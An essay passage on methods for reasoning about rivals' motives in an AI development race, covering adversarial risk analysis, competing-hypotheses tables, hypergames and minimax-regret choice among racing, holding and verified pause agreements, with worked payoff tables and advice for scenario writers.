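*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordinary game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible, whereas real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating. The paper's method can include a rival that does not reason strategically at all, but it needs many inputs. If the rival is trying to predict the client, the analyst also needs probabilities for what the rival thinks the client wants. If the rival can see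 the client's choice before responding, the analyst has to make a separate forecast for each choice. The paper lists applications to convoys, piracy and cybersecurity, but says that methods for learning from a rival's past moves still need work, which is a serious gap for an AI race in which each side moves many times.

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the underlying idea on 96 people in April 2019. One question was whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct forecast, then estimated how likely success would have to be before she acted and how likely she thought success was. Someone who puts the second estimate above the first should expect her to act. About 30% of the direct forecasts contradicted the participant's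 own two estimates, and 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once across three topics. Most of the inconsistent forecasts stayed inconsistent when the researchers asked again.

Splitting the question in two can therefore expose confusion that a direct forecast hides. An adviser could ask colleagues how sure of success Beijing would have to be before starting a secret AI project, and then how sure they think Beijing is. The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether the resulting forecasts are accurate, since it covered only three events. Two of them concerned Coca-Cola and the tennis player Rafael Nadal, and were not much like a government hiding a weapons programme.

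### Trying to rule motives out

Intelligence agencies have their own technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described its eight steps in a chapter of the same name in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then makes a table showing which evidence fits which explanation. The analyst discards evidence that fits every explanation, tries to rule explanations out rather than confirm them, and checks how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence. In the final report, the analyst states how likely each explanation is and which future events would change that assessment.

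The Korea Economic Institute's *Hypothesizing Kim Jong-un* recommends analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for deciding whether North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes serve mainly internal or external purposes. An analyst can apply ACH to Anthropic in the same way.

| Evidence from 2026 | Dominance seeker | Conditional cooperator | Safety-first actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called for the industry to slow down | Fits | Fits | Fits |
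| Weakened its pledge to pause | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Released stronger models while others raced | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Delayed training without an obvious trigger | Fits poorly | Fits, as a first move | Fits |

Only the last row distinguishes a dominance seeker from a conditional cooperator, so an analyst choosing between those two should first ask for the original training schedule.

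Heuer called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but the evidence for this is poor. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. ACH had mixed effects on their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported in 2018 that analysts using ACH gave slightly worse probabilities than analysts who used no set method. In the same study, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61%.

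ACH can also mislead because it takes little account of how likely each explanation was at the start, as Dhami and colleagues point out. After the costly pause in the earlier example, an analyst who had started at 10% for a safety motive should still have thought profit more likely, even though an ACH table would favour safety. Such a table can help lay out an argument, but analysts should get their probabilities elsewhere.

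### When each side is playing a different game

All these methods let the analyst be unsure of the rival's payoffs. A hypergame also allows the rival to be mistaken about the game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) defines it as a set of games, one for each player, showing the choices and outcomes as that player sees them. The analyst ranks the outcomes without putting numbers on them, works out what each player would do in its own version, and combines the moves to find the actual outcome.

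The standard example is the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Dando analysed in 1979. French commanders did not expect German tanks to make their main attack through the Ardennes forest, so the move that beat them was missing from their version of the game. Hypergame theorists call this strategic surprise.

In an AI race, a mistake about a rival's motives may produce no surprise. If two conditional cooperators each take the other for a dominance seeker, both race, and both see what they expected. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) notes that such errors can be stable, because players whose predictions come true have no reason to revise their beliefs. Even years of correct forecasts would not show that either side had understood the other. Only an action the other side did not expect, such as restraint that gives up an advantage, could start to correct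 the error.

One side may also realise that the other is mistaken. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception (Technical Report)* (2021) calls this a second-level hypergame and studies how the better-informed player can exploit the mistake. According to Kulick and Davis, the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War, Norman Schwarzkopf, knew that Iraq's military did not think his forces would seriously consider attacking through the western desert. If one side in an AI race is racing only because of a mistake, the better-informed side might do better to correct it.

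A hypergame needs no probabilities, but the analyst must know how the rival sees the situation, which may be harder to discover than what it wants. The method also cannot supply an option that nobody has thought of. Bennett and Dando analysed the battle nearly 40 years later, so their work shows that a hypergame can describe a surprise, but not whether it would have helped anyone foresee one.

### Choosing a policy for three kinds of rival

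Suppose a client must choose a policy before it knows which type of rival it faces, and the rival can see the choice and respond. The payoffs below are illustrative and follow the earlier stag hunt. If the client races, a conditional cooperator races too, but a safety-first actor still holds. A verified conditional agreement commits the client to hold as long as inspectors confirm that the rival is holding, and it lowers the client's payoff by 0.5.

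| Client's policy | Dominance seeker | Conditional cooperator | Safety-first actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hold unconditionally | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Verified conditional agreement | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An adviser who assumes the rival is hostile looks only at the first column and recommends racing, while one who assumes the rival is a conditional cooperator recommends holding. The agreement is close to the best policy in every column, though it is not the best in any of them.

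A policy's regret is how much less it yields against a given type of rival than the best policy against that type would have yielded.

| Client's policy | Dominance seeker | Conditional cooperator | Safety-first actor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hold unconditionally | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Verified conditional agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Leonard Savage's minimax-regret rule, proposed in 1951, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the agreement. A client that instead chose the policy with the best worst-case payoff would race, because racing never yields less than 2. Davis criticises military planners for judging options only by the worst the enemy could do, because they then overlook what a bolder option might gain. Here, the client would overlook the 1.5 it would gain by offering the agreement to a conditional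 cooperator instead of racing against it.

So far the inspectors have caught every cheat. Suppose they catch a dominance seeker with probability q, and undetected cheating leaves the client with −0.5. Against that type, the agreement is then worth

1.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = 2q − 0.5,

and the regret is 2.5 − 2q. This stays below 2, the largest regret from racing or holding, only while q is above 0.25.

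That threshold is low enough that a client should be suspicious of it. A client who can put a probability d on the rival being a dominance seeker can compare average payoffs. If we leave out the safety-first actor for simplicity and assume perfect inspections, racing is worth 2, holding 4 − 4d and the agreement 3.5 − 2d, so the agreement is best when d is between 25% and 75%. That range shrinks as inspections get worse and disappears at q = 0.5. If q is between 0.25 and 0.5, a client using minimax regret would therefore choose an agreement that no client with a definite value of d would have reason to prefer. Adding the safety-first actor does not change this, because holding is better than the agreement against that type too.

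The rule suits a client that cannot say how likely the types are, but few clients know so little. Even choosing which types to include takes judgement. Suppose the analyst adds a rival that would use the inspections to steal the client's models, leaving the client with −1 under the agreement and 2 if it raced. The agreement's largest regret rises to 3 and the rule no longer picks it, although the calculation ignores how likely such a rival is. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises a similar worry about robust satisficing, a related rule that looks for policies that do well enough across many possible futures. That rule may seem sensible only because people tacitly use the probabilities it claims to avoid.

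Different payoffs can also reverse the ranking. Each row below changes one thing in the original example, and the last three columns show the largest regrets. Inspections are perfect except in the second row.

| Change | Race | Hold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Being overtaken is worth −6 instead of 0, and q is 0.75 | 2 | 8 | 2.5 |
| The agreement costs 2.5 instead of 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
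| Both racing is worth 0 instead of 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, racing has the smallest maximum regret because one undetected cheat could ruin the client. The agreement would have the smallest only if inspectors caught more than 81% of cheats. In the last row, racing against a rival that also races is as bad as being overtaken, so the client loses nothing by holding.

### Writing a scenario with several possible rivals

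A scenario writer can use the same approach without most of the arithmetic. The writer lists types of rival, including the three above and a divided actor, and puts each at the same decision point. For example, an American company finishes a powerful model while China is three months behind, and the United States pauses further training and invites Chinese inspectors.

| China as | What it does | What Americans see |
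|---|---|---|
| Dominance seeker | Agrees to pause and moves its best researchers to a secret site | A pause, then rumours of a secret site |
| Conditional cooperator | Sends inspectors, then pauses | A pause after some delay |
| Safety-first actor | Pauses at once | An immediate pause |
| Divided government | The leadership agrees to pause, but a ministry keeps funding one laboratory | A pause, then rumours of a secret site |

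Next, the writer looks for places where the plot depends on the rival being one type. Suppose the American president hears the rumours, calls off the pause and orders a crash programme. The story works if the Chinese government seeks dominance. If it is divided, the president may have thrown away a deal that its leadership wanted to keep. The writer can leave the scene as it is, but should know that the ending depends on this assumption about the rival. Plan A avoids some of this dependence by making its deal resistant to cheating.

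Before writing the next scene, the writer should choose an observation that would help distinguish the two types that look alike. Suppose American officials privately tell Beijing where the site is. The writer might decide that a divided government would have a 50% chance of closing it within a month and a dominance seeker a 20% chance, because the dominance seeker would probably deny everything. If the president thought the two types equally likely, a closure should raise the probability of a divided government to 71%, and a refusal should lower it to 38%. A president who becomes certain after either response is making a mistake. People do make such mistakes, but the writer should include this one only on purpose.

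The last step is to repeat the analysis with the sides reversed. Beijing may see the American pause as an attempt by a dominance seeker to gain time while its model improves itself. The American government may also be divided, with one department funding the work that another has promised to stop. An author who explains a secret Chinese site as deliberate deceit and a secret American one as a bureaucratic mix-up needs a reason for the difference. The Asan Forum's *North Korean Intentions* sets out a benign and a malign account of one government's aims, and an author could write both kinds of account for each side.

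### The costs of keeping several models

The number of storylines grows quickly. If the client has three choices at each of three decision points, there are 27 paths, and with four types of rival there are 108, which is more than anyone will read. A writer can instead follow a single story until two types of rival would act differently, branch there, and drop any branch in which the client would act the same way anyway. Davis's limit of two or three models is sensible here too, though it leaves some possibilities unexplored.

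Precise numbers also look more reliable than they are. The required detection rate, for example, follows exactly from made-up payoffs, and changing one of them moved it from 25% to 81%. An analyst who reports such numbers should say how much the payoffs could change before the advice would change.

Using several models can also become an excuse for not having an opinion. An adviser who says that the rival might be any of four types can't be wrong but tells the client very little. Eventually somebody has to sign the agreement or refuse it. The adviser can leave the rival's motive open and still say whether the chance that it is a dominance seeker is closer to 10% or 60%. With the original payoffs and good inspections, a 10% chance favours holding and a 60% chance favours the agreement.
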